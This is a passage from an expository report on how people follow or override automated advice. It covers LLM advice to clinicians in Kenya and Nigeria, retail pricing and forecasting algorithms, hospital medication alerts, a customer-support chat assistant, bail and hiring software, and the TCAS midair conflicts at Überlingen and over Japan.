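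### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The same panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It judged 49.4% of the advice definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so. It rated 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Agweyu and colleagues' flow diagram links the quality of each piece of advice to the clinician's response and then to the panel's verdict on that response. The panel considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice justified in 284 cases and unjustified in 716. Clinicians rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed at least some of it.

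The panel probably thought that many clinicians followed too little of a good recommendation. If it approved of all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805, or 11%. A clinician might follow part of the advice in a red alert, such as by adding the missing diagnosis but not the recommended test. Counting alerts only as "accepted" or "overridden" would misclassify that response.

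The verdicts are limited evidence of underreliance. The panel judged the decisions from documents, whereas the clinician saw the patient and may have known that the patient couldn't afford the test or had already refused it. Without a recorded override reason, a reviewer can't tell these cases from carelessness. "Safe and appropriate" is also a lower standard than "necessary". Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is seldom wrong. If her experience is typical, many of the alerts in the 92% were correct but of little use to the clinician.

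### The same patient, seen by a physician

Both Penda studies relied partly on people who read the record but never met the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) included a way to check such judgements. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker revised it. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later rated the health worker's two plans without being told which had been revised.

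The researchers randomised only the order in which the physician saw the two plans. Because of a software error, they did not start doing this until 25 February 2025, so the ratings come from patients seen after that date. No health worker revised a plan without receiving advice, so any improvement could have come partly from taking a second look, and the study would tend to overstate the benefit of the advice.

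The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans. But the physicians found some error in the treatment in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions did not significantly reduce this share. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, while the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

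Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic physicians to rate the plans for 59 of the patients from the records alone. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients recorded a drop of less than 4 points, which was not significant. The academics may have been better judges, since they had more training and seem to have given more weight to untreated high blood pressure. The researchers also chose these patients because their ratings were unusual. Still, the gap is a reason to be cautious about the large improvements in the Penda studies' record reviews, which found both better paperwork and better decisions but can't fully separate the two.

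The study also measured how well people choose among recommendations. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5, to classify whether each recommendation would move the health worker's plan closer to the physician's or further from it. The last column is calculated from their averages.

| Effect of the recommendation | Average number per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Closer to the physician's plan** | 1.98 | 37% |
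| **Further from it** | 1.32 | 34% |
| **Unclear** | 0.45 | 19% |
| **All recommendations** | 3.76 | 34% |

Suppose the recommendations in the first row are right and all the others are wrong. A health worker who accepted everything would then have made the right choice 53% of the time. The actual health workers, who rejected two-thirds of the advice, also made the right choice 53% of the time. They were slightly better than chance at telling good advice from bad, but rejecting bad advice only made up for the good advice they turned down. Similarly, an operator in the earlier table who had some ability to spot wrong prompts gained nothing by using it.

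The health workers were better at telling helpful from unhelpful advice when it concerned care instructions, such as what to do at home, than when it concerned laboratory tests. For care instructions, they followed 34% of the helpful recommendations and 11% of those that moved the plan further from the physician's. For laboratory tests, the figures were 48% and 45%. Health workers can perhaps judge from experience whether advice about rest or fluids suits a patient, whereas the value of a test depends on what it would find. This fits the argument that people use advice well when they can check it, though Abaluck and colleagues did not design the study to test that.

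Missing facts explain part of the bad advice. When the researchers gave the model the physician's observations instead of the health worker's, its recommendations about tests moved somewhat closer to the physician's choices, but its other recommendations barely changed. A model can't respond to a symptom that nobody wrote down, and a reason based on incomplete notes would look as sound as one based on complete notes.

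People can also misread a sound recommendation. One health worker received a recommendation from the model to make sure that a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the treatment was right, but the revised plan called for treatment without a test, which the recommendation was meant to prevent.

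### A formula that staff could argue with

The field trial that comes closest to testing the effect of an understandable reason is described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees at a fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

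Half of the recommendations came from a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, a method staff could understand. The other half came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and staff could not see how it reached its answers. Staff accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

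DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions, in 31 sessions. When the simple model recommended something surprising, staff came up with an explanation of how the sales figures had led to the recommendation, found a fault in that explanation and overruled the model. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject advice because they believe they understand a complex process better than they do. It closely resembles what Altintas and colleagues suspected in the bread-shop experiment, and the interviews add some evidence from people who do such work for a living.

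However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to understand the model, because the two models also used different data. Staff also knew that their colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the interviews suggested that this reassured them. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance of that model both to this involvement and to the difference in how well staff could understand the models. If the same colleagues had helped to build the simple model, the gap might have shrunk or vanished. Penda also used respected colleagues to win clinicians over, so operators in both places had a reason to trust the tool that was unrelated to what appeared on the screen.

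Zara, another fashion company, got the opposite result. According to IESE Business School, Zara's managers often overrode software that recommended sale prices, particularly when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara then gave them feedback on the revenue from their decisions in a form that was easier to interpret, and adherence rose among the managers who had overridden the software most. The evidence is usage data from seven sales campaigns. The two findings are compatible because Tapestry's staff could see a formula and look for faults in it, while Zara's managers could see what their own decisions had earned. For the refund prompt, the equivalent feedback would be a weekly summary of how many customers called back after the worker followed the prompt and how many after the worker overrode it.

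### Making people justify an override, or preventing it

An employer can also make overriding harder, for example by requiring the operator to write a justification that others can read. Meeker and colleagues (2016), among others, call this "accountable justification". The requirement might make people reconsider before departing from good advice. It might also make any departure more trouble than it is worth, which would suppress good overrides along with bad ones.

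The Nigerian study may contain an unintended example of the second effect. After each patient, health workers could report that the model had made an error, but they had to document any error they reported. They reported errors for 0.5% of patients. In a questionnaire at the end of their time in the study, 56% of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the advice had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the compulsory explanation may have discouraged reporting. This is only weak evidence, because the sample is small and a few errors over many patients could produce both figures. Still, a company that requires a paragraph for every override shouldn't conclude from a low number of overrides that its prompts are nearly always right.

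Designers can also make advice easier to follow. For example, an alert about kidney disease can open with the recommended orders already ticked, so the doctor has to act only to decline them. If such an alert changes prescribing, the change may be due as much to the ticked boxes as to the medical explanation above them. Researchers could distinguish the two effects only with a trial that varied them separately.

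A hard stop is the most restrictive option because clinicians cannot override it, so their decisions can be no better than the prompts. Among the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed in Kenya, 918 contained good advice, and clinicians followed much of it only in part. Hard stops would have enforced that advice, but also 42 pieces of advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. The harm from a few blocked decisions can outweigh a general improvement. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a hard stop in a trial that ended early because the block delayed treatment that patients needed.

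Blocking overrides can be worthwhile where mistakes cost only money. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments in which the company prevented staff from changing its pricing algorithm's decisions. Profits rose on average. The gain came mainly from blocking the changes that the researchers had predicted would turn out worst, and it shrank as the predicted quality of the change improved. A company with enough records could therefore block only the overrides that usually go wrong and allow the rest. Zalando could measure the result in profit, and its second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries. A clinic or a call centre would first need a comparable record of which overrides had turned out to be right.

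## Records of what operators override at work

Without a record like Zalando's of what each override earned, an employer has only its software's log of each prompt and what the operator did next. These logs cover far more decisions than a trial could, all made during ordinary work, but someone has to judge the overrides afterwards to learn how good they were.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

The largest body of such records concerns alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Both rates depended on the type of alert.

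| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| **Allergy** | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| **Interaction between drugs** | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| **Dose** | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| **Kidney function** | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| **Older patients** | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Allergy alerts are the clearest example of warnings that clinicians override for good reason. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) analysed more than 150,000 of them in one US health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of the alerts for hospital patients, and independent reviewers considered over 96% of the overrides appropriate. Patients had often taken the drug before without a reaction. If a hospital stopped clinicians from overriding these alerts, it would mostly withhold drugs that patients could safely take.

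Nanji, Seger and colleagues examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of alert in the study, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but the rate varied widely by type. Reviewers approved of 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5% of overrides of allergy alerts. They approved of 26.4% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2% for those prompted by poor kidney function. A campaign at this hospital to reduce overrides in general would have pushed clinicians to obey many alerts they were right to reject.

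The review's lowest override rate, 46.2%, also comes from this hospital, although Nanji and colleagues report 73.3% in their own summary. The lower figure may cover all six types of alert and the higher one only three. Anyone comparing override rates between hospitals needs to check which alerts each study counted.

### How reviewers decide that an override was appropriate

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, a group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses usually wrote criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines, published research and their own experience. Reviewers then compared the clinician's stated reason and the patient's record with those criteria. Nanji and colleagues, for example, accepted only reasons that their framework allowed for that alert. Reviewers agreed closely with each other (kappas of 0.79 to 0.97), so they applied the criteria consistently, but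 different criteria could have produced different results.

Such differences probably explain much of the range for drug interactions, from 0% to 95%. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a study of intensive care units at a US hospital, used one of the stricter standards. Its reviewers considered an override inappropriate if the interaction put the patient at risk of harm, however rare that harm was. They judged all 15 of the interaction overrides they examined to be inappropriate. Most of these interactions could disturb the heart's rhythm, and patients in intensive care are already under close observation, so the clinicians may have thought they could manage the risk. Reviewers who considered whether the clinicians had managed the risk might have approved some of these overrides.

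The review's lowest overall rate of appropriate overrides, 29.4%, comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which concerns drugs that can be dangerous when the kidneys are working poorly. Reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped only briefly below the threshold. Of the 584 prescribers, 40 triggered almost half of the alerts. They overrode 90.5% of their alerts, while the other prescribers overrode 70%. These 40 may have seen so many alerts that they stopped reading them, or their patients may have had more complicated illnesses.

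Poly and colleagues found that only five of the 23 studies looked at what happened to patients, and all five reported more harm from drugs after inappropriate overrides. This suggests that the reviewers' criteria identified riskier decisions.

### An emergency department where most alerts were irrelevant

Reviewers can also judge the alert itself, which lets them distinguish all four outcomes of following or overriding a prompt. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, did this in the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. The software displayed warnings as text beside the prescription, and doctors did not have to respond. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant.

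| | Doctor's response appropriate | Doctor's response inappropriate | Reviewers could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert relevant** | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| **Alert irrelevant** | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors in Seoul responded appropriately to 353 alerts, or 92.4%. A doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately to 354. Of the 28 alerts that mattered, the Seoul doctors responded inappropriately to 15.

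Park and colleagues took their sample from 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, because they expected those to be the least relevant, and they left out drug interactions. The 7.3% figure is therefore not typical of the hospital's alerts. The reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate on whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and fair on whether the response was appropriate (0.28). They settled disagreements by discussion.

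The study also found that the log undercounted overrides. According to the log, doctors had overridden 200 of the 382 alerts and changed the order in the other 182. When the reviewers read the patients' records, they found that many doctors had removed the prescription and then entered the same one again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, which brought the total to 355. So at least 155 of the 182 alerts that doctors appeared to have followed were overrides. An employer that relies on the first click can greatly overestimate adherence. In the refund example, a worker might accept the discount prompt to clear it from the screen and then issue the refund a minute later.

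### What override reasons reveal

Asking for a reason should help separate these cases. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, tested how reliable such reasons are by comparing them with what doctors did next. They studied drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices in the Boston area, which had already removed many unhelpful alerts. Prescribers still overrode about 60% of the 24,849 alerts. To override an alert, they had to choose a reason from a menu: they would monitor the patient, they would adjust the dose, the patient had already tolerated the combination, there was no reasonable alternative, or "other", with a box for details.

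Slight and colleagues randomly selected eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. The most common reason, given for 44% of these 496 overrides, was "Will monitor as recommended". The researchers then checked the records of 121 patients whose doctors had given this reason for an override that passed an initial review. The doctors had ordered the relevant test in time for only 43 of them (35.5%). For warfarin, a blood thinner, that meant a clotting test within three weeks. Some doctors may have monitored the patient in other ways, such as by asking about symptoms, and others may have intended to order the test and forgotten. But a hospital that takes "will monitor" to mean the patient was monitored will often be wrong.

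The initial review judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68%) appropriate, but the prescriber did what the override reason implied in only 214 of those. If an override counts as appropriate only when the prescriber follows through, the share falls to 43%.

Prescribers chose "other" for 98 overrides but wrote an explanation for only 18 of them. Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of the remaining 80. In 47 cases, the patient had previously received both drugs together, so "patient has already tolerated combination" may have been available on the menu. An empty box is therefore weak evidence that the doctor had no reason. The doctor may not have wanted to type one, or may have picked the quickest option.

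The reasons clinicians report also depend on the options in the menu. The Boston menu had no option for saying the alert was wrong. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, had overridden 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The two most common reasons, worded the same as in Boston, were again that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). The reasons could match because the two hospitals practise medicine similarly, or just because their menus are similar.

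In the intensive care study, the menu did include "Inaccurate warning", but clinicians could also override without giving a reason. They chose "Inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides (1.0%), and just 22 of the 493 clinicians ever used it. Reviewers examined the 93 of these overrides that concerned allergies, doses or interactions and agreed with 61 of them. In one case, a patient's severe reaction to seafood appeared in the record as an allergy to iodine, which set off an alert about the heart drug amiodarone.

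Only one of the 48 allergy overrides led to a correction of the allergy record while the patient was in intensive care, so the same false alert could easily appear for the next doctor. The hospital's previous software had offered to delete an allergy when a clinician overrode the alert because the allergy was wrong. That seems a better use of a menu than collecting reasons for a report, because the clinician's few seconds of effort improve the next prompt.

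Typed comments are scarcer than menu choices but can be more specific, because they can describe faults that the prompt's designer didn't anticipate. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, classified every alert rule in their database that had at least ten override comments, to see whether the comments could reveal broken rules. They found many more malfunctions than they had expected, and recommend that hospitals monitor all override comments. For hospitals without the staff to do this, they suggest searching for words that annoyed clinicians tend to use. At the intensive care hospital, many overrides had no comments to search, because the software didn't let clinicians add one after choosing a reason from the menu.

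### Finding alerts that have gone wrong

Even without reasons, a count of overrides can identify alerts worth investigating. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe a method they developed at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, with data from January to June 2023. They examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies. They ranked the alerts by how often staff overrode them, plotted each one over time to find sudden changes, and broke the counts down by site, department and type of user.

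Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers presented these results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who discussed why each alert existed and why people overrode it. The table shows four of the worst alerts.

| Alert | Times it appeared | Share overridden | The panel's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home medications not verified** | 303,166 | 99% | It reached physicians who opened the list before the pharmacist had finished |
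| **Emergency department not on the treatment team** | 169,922 | 97% | It appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record |
| **Suicidal thoughts** | 141,431 | 98% | A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general list set it off, whatever the reason for admission |
| **Incomplete blood transfusion record** | 117,186 | 96% | It asked for documentation that staff could not complete during the visit |

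A better stated reason would have helped little with any of these. Even if the first alert had explained clearly that nobody had verified the medications, the physician would still have had to wait for the pharmacist. The alert needed to appear to a different person or at a different time. Tailoring alerts to the operator's role is a promising remedy for faults like this. The panel also attributed four of the eight most overridden stable alerts to regulatory requirements, so a manager can't always remove an alert just because staff ignore it.

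Overrides of another alert, which warned that a patient did not have the right isolation precautions for an infection, rose sharply in April 2023. The panel didn't recognise the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software. It took interviews with staff and managers to learn that the rise had come around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks for COVID-19. The alert had originally helped infection-control staff check on patients, and someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

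The method can't detect an alert that has stopped appearing, because nobody can override an alert they never see. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures are particularly hard to detect and that malfunctions often last for long periods. Common causes include software upgrades, changes to codes, and staff disabling a rule by accident. A hospital could catch some of these failures by watching for sudden drops in how often an alert appears. It would still miss an alert whose wrong advice everyone follows, because that alert would have a high adherence rate.

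### A chat assistant for customer support

Call-centre records differ usefully from hospital records because the employer already measures how quickly workers finish and whether they solve the customer's problem. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 technical support workers at a large US software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company introduced an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT language models, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used the customer's messages to suggest replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore, and offered links to the company's technical documents.

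The paper doesn't describe the assistant giving reasons for its suggestions. In its example, the assistant suggests phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" without explaining why. The closest it came to giving a reason was a link to a document, which could let a worker check a technical answer. The assistant made no suggestion when it had too little relevant training data. In normal periods, 30–40% of chats had no suggestions.

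Workers got the assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare changes among those who had it with changes among those who didn't yet. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The increase was 36% among the least skilled fifth of workers and zero among the most skilled fifth. So prompts without reasons can be useful, at least for less experienced workers in a job where most mistakes do little harm. The study can't show whether adding reasons would have made the prompts more useful.

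On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions. At first, those with over a year in the job followed about 30%, compared with 37% among those with under three months. Over five months, every group followed more, and the gap closed. The third of workers who had followed the fewest suggestions at the start, under 20%, raised their rate the most.

Workers who followed more suggestions in their first month also gained more from the assistant. Productivity rose by about 10% among the fifth who followed the fewest and by close to 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the workers who followed the most may have been those with the most to gain, so the difference doesn't show that the others should have followed more. A worker who already knew the answers had less use for the suggestions and was right to ignore more of them.

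The measure of adherence may also overstate how much the company's best workers relied on the assistant. The company counted a suggestion as followed if the worker copied it or typed something very similar. The assistant had learned partly from the best workers' chats, so its suggestions probably resembled what they would have written anyway.

The best workers are also the main reason to doubt that rising adherence was entirely a good sign. Their adherence rose as quickly as everyone else's, but their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant's suggestions may have distracted these workers or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Managers estimated that bonuses, which usually depended on speed and on solving problems, made up 20–40% of a typical worker's pay. A worker could therefore have benefited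 from saving time on a reply, even with a small loss of quality. The company might lose more in the long run, because it used these workers' chats to train the assistant.

During outages, workers who had used the assistant for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Those who had used it for only a month were not much faster. Only workers who had followed many suggestions at the start showed this improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

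The conclusion is plausible, but the outage figures are odd. During outages, chats were 15–25% shorter than before, but only 10–15% shorter when the assistant was working. Taken literally, this would mean workers did better without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the estimates are noisy and customers may have brought different problems during outages. They also had no data on whether workers solved the problem in each chat, so they could measure only speed.

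### The choice that nobody made

The company knew how each chat ended, but not how it would have ended if the worker had sent the suggestion. Every record of overrides has this gap, which is most serious when the decision is about a person's freedom or livelihood. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied hiring managers, and Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite both among the studies in which people and software together did worse than either did alone.

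It is hard to tell from court records whether a judge was right to override software that recommended release. Suppose the software recommends releasing 1,000 defendants before trial and the judge detains 100 of them anyway. Of the 900 released, 90 commit another offence. If the judge picked the 100 at random, about 10 of them would also have offended if released. If the judge noticed a danger that the software missed, the number might have been 60. The records would be the same in both cases, because they don't include what the detained defendants would have done if released.

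When the judge instead releases someone the software recommended detaining, the court can see the result. A court that counted only visible mistakes would blame judges for bad releases but never for needless detentions, which would encourage them to detain more people.

Comparing judges can supply some of the missing information. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar cases in which the software recommends release. The first detains 50 people, and 100 of the 950 released offend. The second detains 100, and 80 of the 900 released offend. Detaining 50 more people led to 20 fewer offences, so about 40% of the extra detainees would have offended. That is well above the rate of about 10% among those released, which suggests that the second judge's extra overrides were not random. Whether preventing 20 offences justifies detaining 30 people who would not have offended is a separate question.

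This calculation depends on two assumptions. The judges must receive similar cases, which is reasonable if the court assigns cases at random. The second judge must also have detained everyone the first would have detained. If the judges instead disagree about who is dangerous, the 20 offences can't be attributed to the 50 extra detainees.

Hiring records have the same gap. A manager who rejects the software's first choice learns how long the person hired instead stays, but not how long the rejected applicant would have stayed. A researcher can compare managers who override often with managers who rarely do. If the first group's employees consistently leave sooner, the overrides probably aren't helping. But managers might override more when filling unpleasant jobs that people leave anyway, so the researcher has to compare managers filling similar jobs from similar applicants. If the firm later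 hired some of the rejected applicants, how long they stayed gives a more direct comparison, though these applicants may have been unusually keen.

A software fault can let researchers test whether operators use information beyond the automated advice, without knowing how each case turned out. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-welfare call screeners, who decide whether a report about a child needs investigating, during a period when they saw wrong risk scores. If researchers can work out afterwards what each score should have been, they can compare how often screeners followed wrong scores and right ones. Screeners who follow the wrong ones less often, without knowing about the fault, must be using other information, such as what the caller told them.

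But it covers only mistakes in calculating the score. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family. To count those mistakes, the agency would have to know what happened after each decision and what would have happened after the opposite one. If a screener overrides a high score and closes the case, nobody visits the family, and the agency may hear nothing more unless someone calls again.

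## Accident reports on conflicting instructions

Aircraft accident investigators often have a fuller record of a single decision than hospitals or courts do. Flight recorders capture the pilots' control inputs and conversation, and the collision-avoidance computers may store the advice they gave. In two cases, these records show how a crew responded when a controller's instruction was the opposite of the software's.

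### How two aircraft coordinate

TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system, works independently of air traffic control. Each aircraft's unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and predicts how close they will come. At high altitude, it announces "Traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest approach, so the crew can look for the other aircraft. If the danger remains with 35 seconds left, it issues a resolution advisory. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units choose opposite directions, so one crew hears "Climb, climb" and the other hears "Descend, descend".

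These advisories call for a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height and their crews have 30 seconds to move (ignoring the time it takes to reach the full rate). If both crews comply, the aircraft end up 1,500 feet apart. If one complies and the other stays level, the aircraft end up 750 feet apart. If one complies and the other does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they stay at the same height. Ignoring the advisory is therefore much safer than doing the opposite.

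### The near-miss over Japan

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing towards 39,000 feet after leaving Tokyo. Flight 958, a DC-10 from the same airline, was cruising across its path at 37,000 feet. Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed what happened from the recordings.

About 44 seconds before the aircraft passed each other, a trainee controller who had confused the two flights told flight 907 to descend because of traffic. The captain of flight 907 reduced thrust and began to lower the nose. Almost immediately, TCAS issued advisories for flight 907 to climb and flight 958 to descend. Flight 958 followed its advisory, but the captain of flight 907 kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

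The trainee then twice told flight 958 to turn and got no reply. The supervisor took over and told flight 957 to descend, but no flight with that number was in the area. The supervisor then told flight 907 to climb and also got no reply. In the last few seconds, the captain of flight 907 pushed the nose down sharply and passed below the DC-10. Aviation Safety Network puts the distance between the aircraft at 105 to 165 metres horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically. The manoeuvre injured 100 people on flight 907, nine of them seriously.

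The captain gave sensible reasons for continuing to descend. He thought the controller could see the whole traffic situation. He had already reduced the engines to idle and feared that the aircraft would stall if he pulled up. He could also see the DC-10, which appeared to be flying level. He didn't know that TCAS had just told the DC-10's crew to descend. His display did not show the DC-10 descending until 19 seconds after his advisory to climb.

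The controllers did not know about the advisories either. The airline instructed pilots in its manual to report an advisory once they had finished the manoeuvre, and flight 958's report came about ten seconds after the aircraft had passed each other.

Investigators know more about what the captain did than about why he did it. He remembered the "Traffic, traffic" warning sounding just as he began to descend, but the recordings show that it sounded eight seconds before the controller's instruction.

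### The collision at Überlingen

Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both and was also handling a delayed flight from a second workstation. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

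| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| **50** | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in both aircraft |
| **43** | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| **36** | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both crews begin to descend |
| **33** | The Tupolev's copilot says "It says 'climb'"; the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
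| **29** | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| **22** | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster, and its crew complies |
| **13** | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller is busy with the delayed flight and doesn't hear |
| **8** | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster; the copilot again says "It says 'climb'!" |
| **0** | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

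Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level.

In both cases the controller spoke seven or eight seconds before TCAS issued its advisory, so the crews had already committed to descending. Obeying TCAS would have meant reversing a manoeuvre as well as disobeying a person. The Tupolev's crew briefly pulled the control column back after the copilot spoke. The controller then repeated the instruction, which ended the crew's discussion, and they pushed the column forward again.

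The controller had also given a true reason, "I have crossing traffic", but it explained only why the Tupolev had to move and would have supported a climb as well as a descent. He later said the traffic was to the right, when it was to the left.

TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at such similar rates that they never met this condition.

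### What the manuals said, and the rule that followed

The two investigation reports quote many of the instructions that existed at the time. Some left the decision to the pilot, and others contradicted themselves.

| Document | Instruction to pilots |
|---|---|
| **ICAO's procedures for pilots** | Use "best judgement and full authority" to resolve the conflict |
| **ICAO's technical annex** | Avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory |
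| **TCAS manufacturer's guide** | Treat TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, but follow an advisory that is inconsistent with a controller's clearance |
| **Tupolev flight manual** | Treat looking out and obeying controllers as the most important protection, but never manoeuvre against an advisory |
| **Japan Airlines' manuals** | Follow an advisory unless this seems unsafe or you have better information about its cause |
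| **US guidance** | Do not manoeuvre against an advisory because of a controller's instruction |
| **UK guidance** | If a controller and TCAS conflict, follow TCAS |

The US and UK guidance was clear, but it did not apply to either crew. The captain of flight 907 could have argued that his manuals allowed his decision, because he thought a climb was unsafe and believed he could see what the other aircraft was doing. The BFU concluded that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and listed this among the causes of the collision.

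The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission published its report 11 days after Überlingen and recommended that ICAO explicitly tell pilots to comply with advisories. The BFU made a similar recommendation that autumn, and ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*, an encyclopaedia article.

According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, the resulting rule gives a TCAS advisory precedence over a controller's instruction. Pilots must follow the advisory even if they think they can see the other aircraft. They may decline if following it would clearly endanger their own aircraft, but they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

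This seems a good rule, mainly because crews know which instruction to follow before a conflict arises. In the laboratory experiments with disagreeing advisers, people could take time to decide whom to believe, but the Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds. Every crew also needs to follow the same rule, since a pilot who obeys TCAS is relying on the other aircraft's pilot to do the same.

### How often pilots comply

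Neither accident report can show how often such conflicts occur or how they usually end, because there may be no investigation when a crew obeys a controller against TCAS and the aircraft pass safely. Investigators also know the outcome before they start, which can make the right choice look more obvious than it was. Descending on a controller's order was normal practice, and pilots had done it safely on many flights.

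Radar can provide some of the missing numbers. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used recordings from core European airspace to check whether pilots flew their advisories correctly. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, covers nine million flight hours and classifies only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international federations of pilots and controllers, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

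According to FlightGlobal, pilots' compliance with "climb" and "descend" advisories never exceeded 30%. Reactions opposite to the advisory reached 22%, and about half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even though the researchers allowed a generous margin.

These alarming noncompliance figures include pilots who started to climb late or too gently, so they don't mean that most pilots ignore TCAS. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, although pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that the study is poorly suited to measuring the effect on safety. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* states that the researchers did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so the figures don't show how many were obeying a controller.

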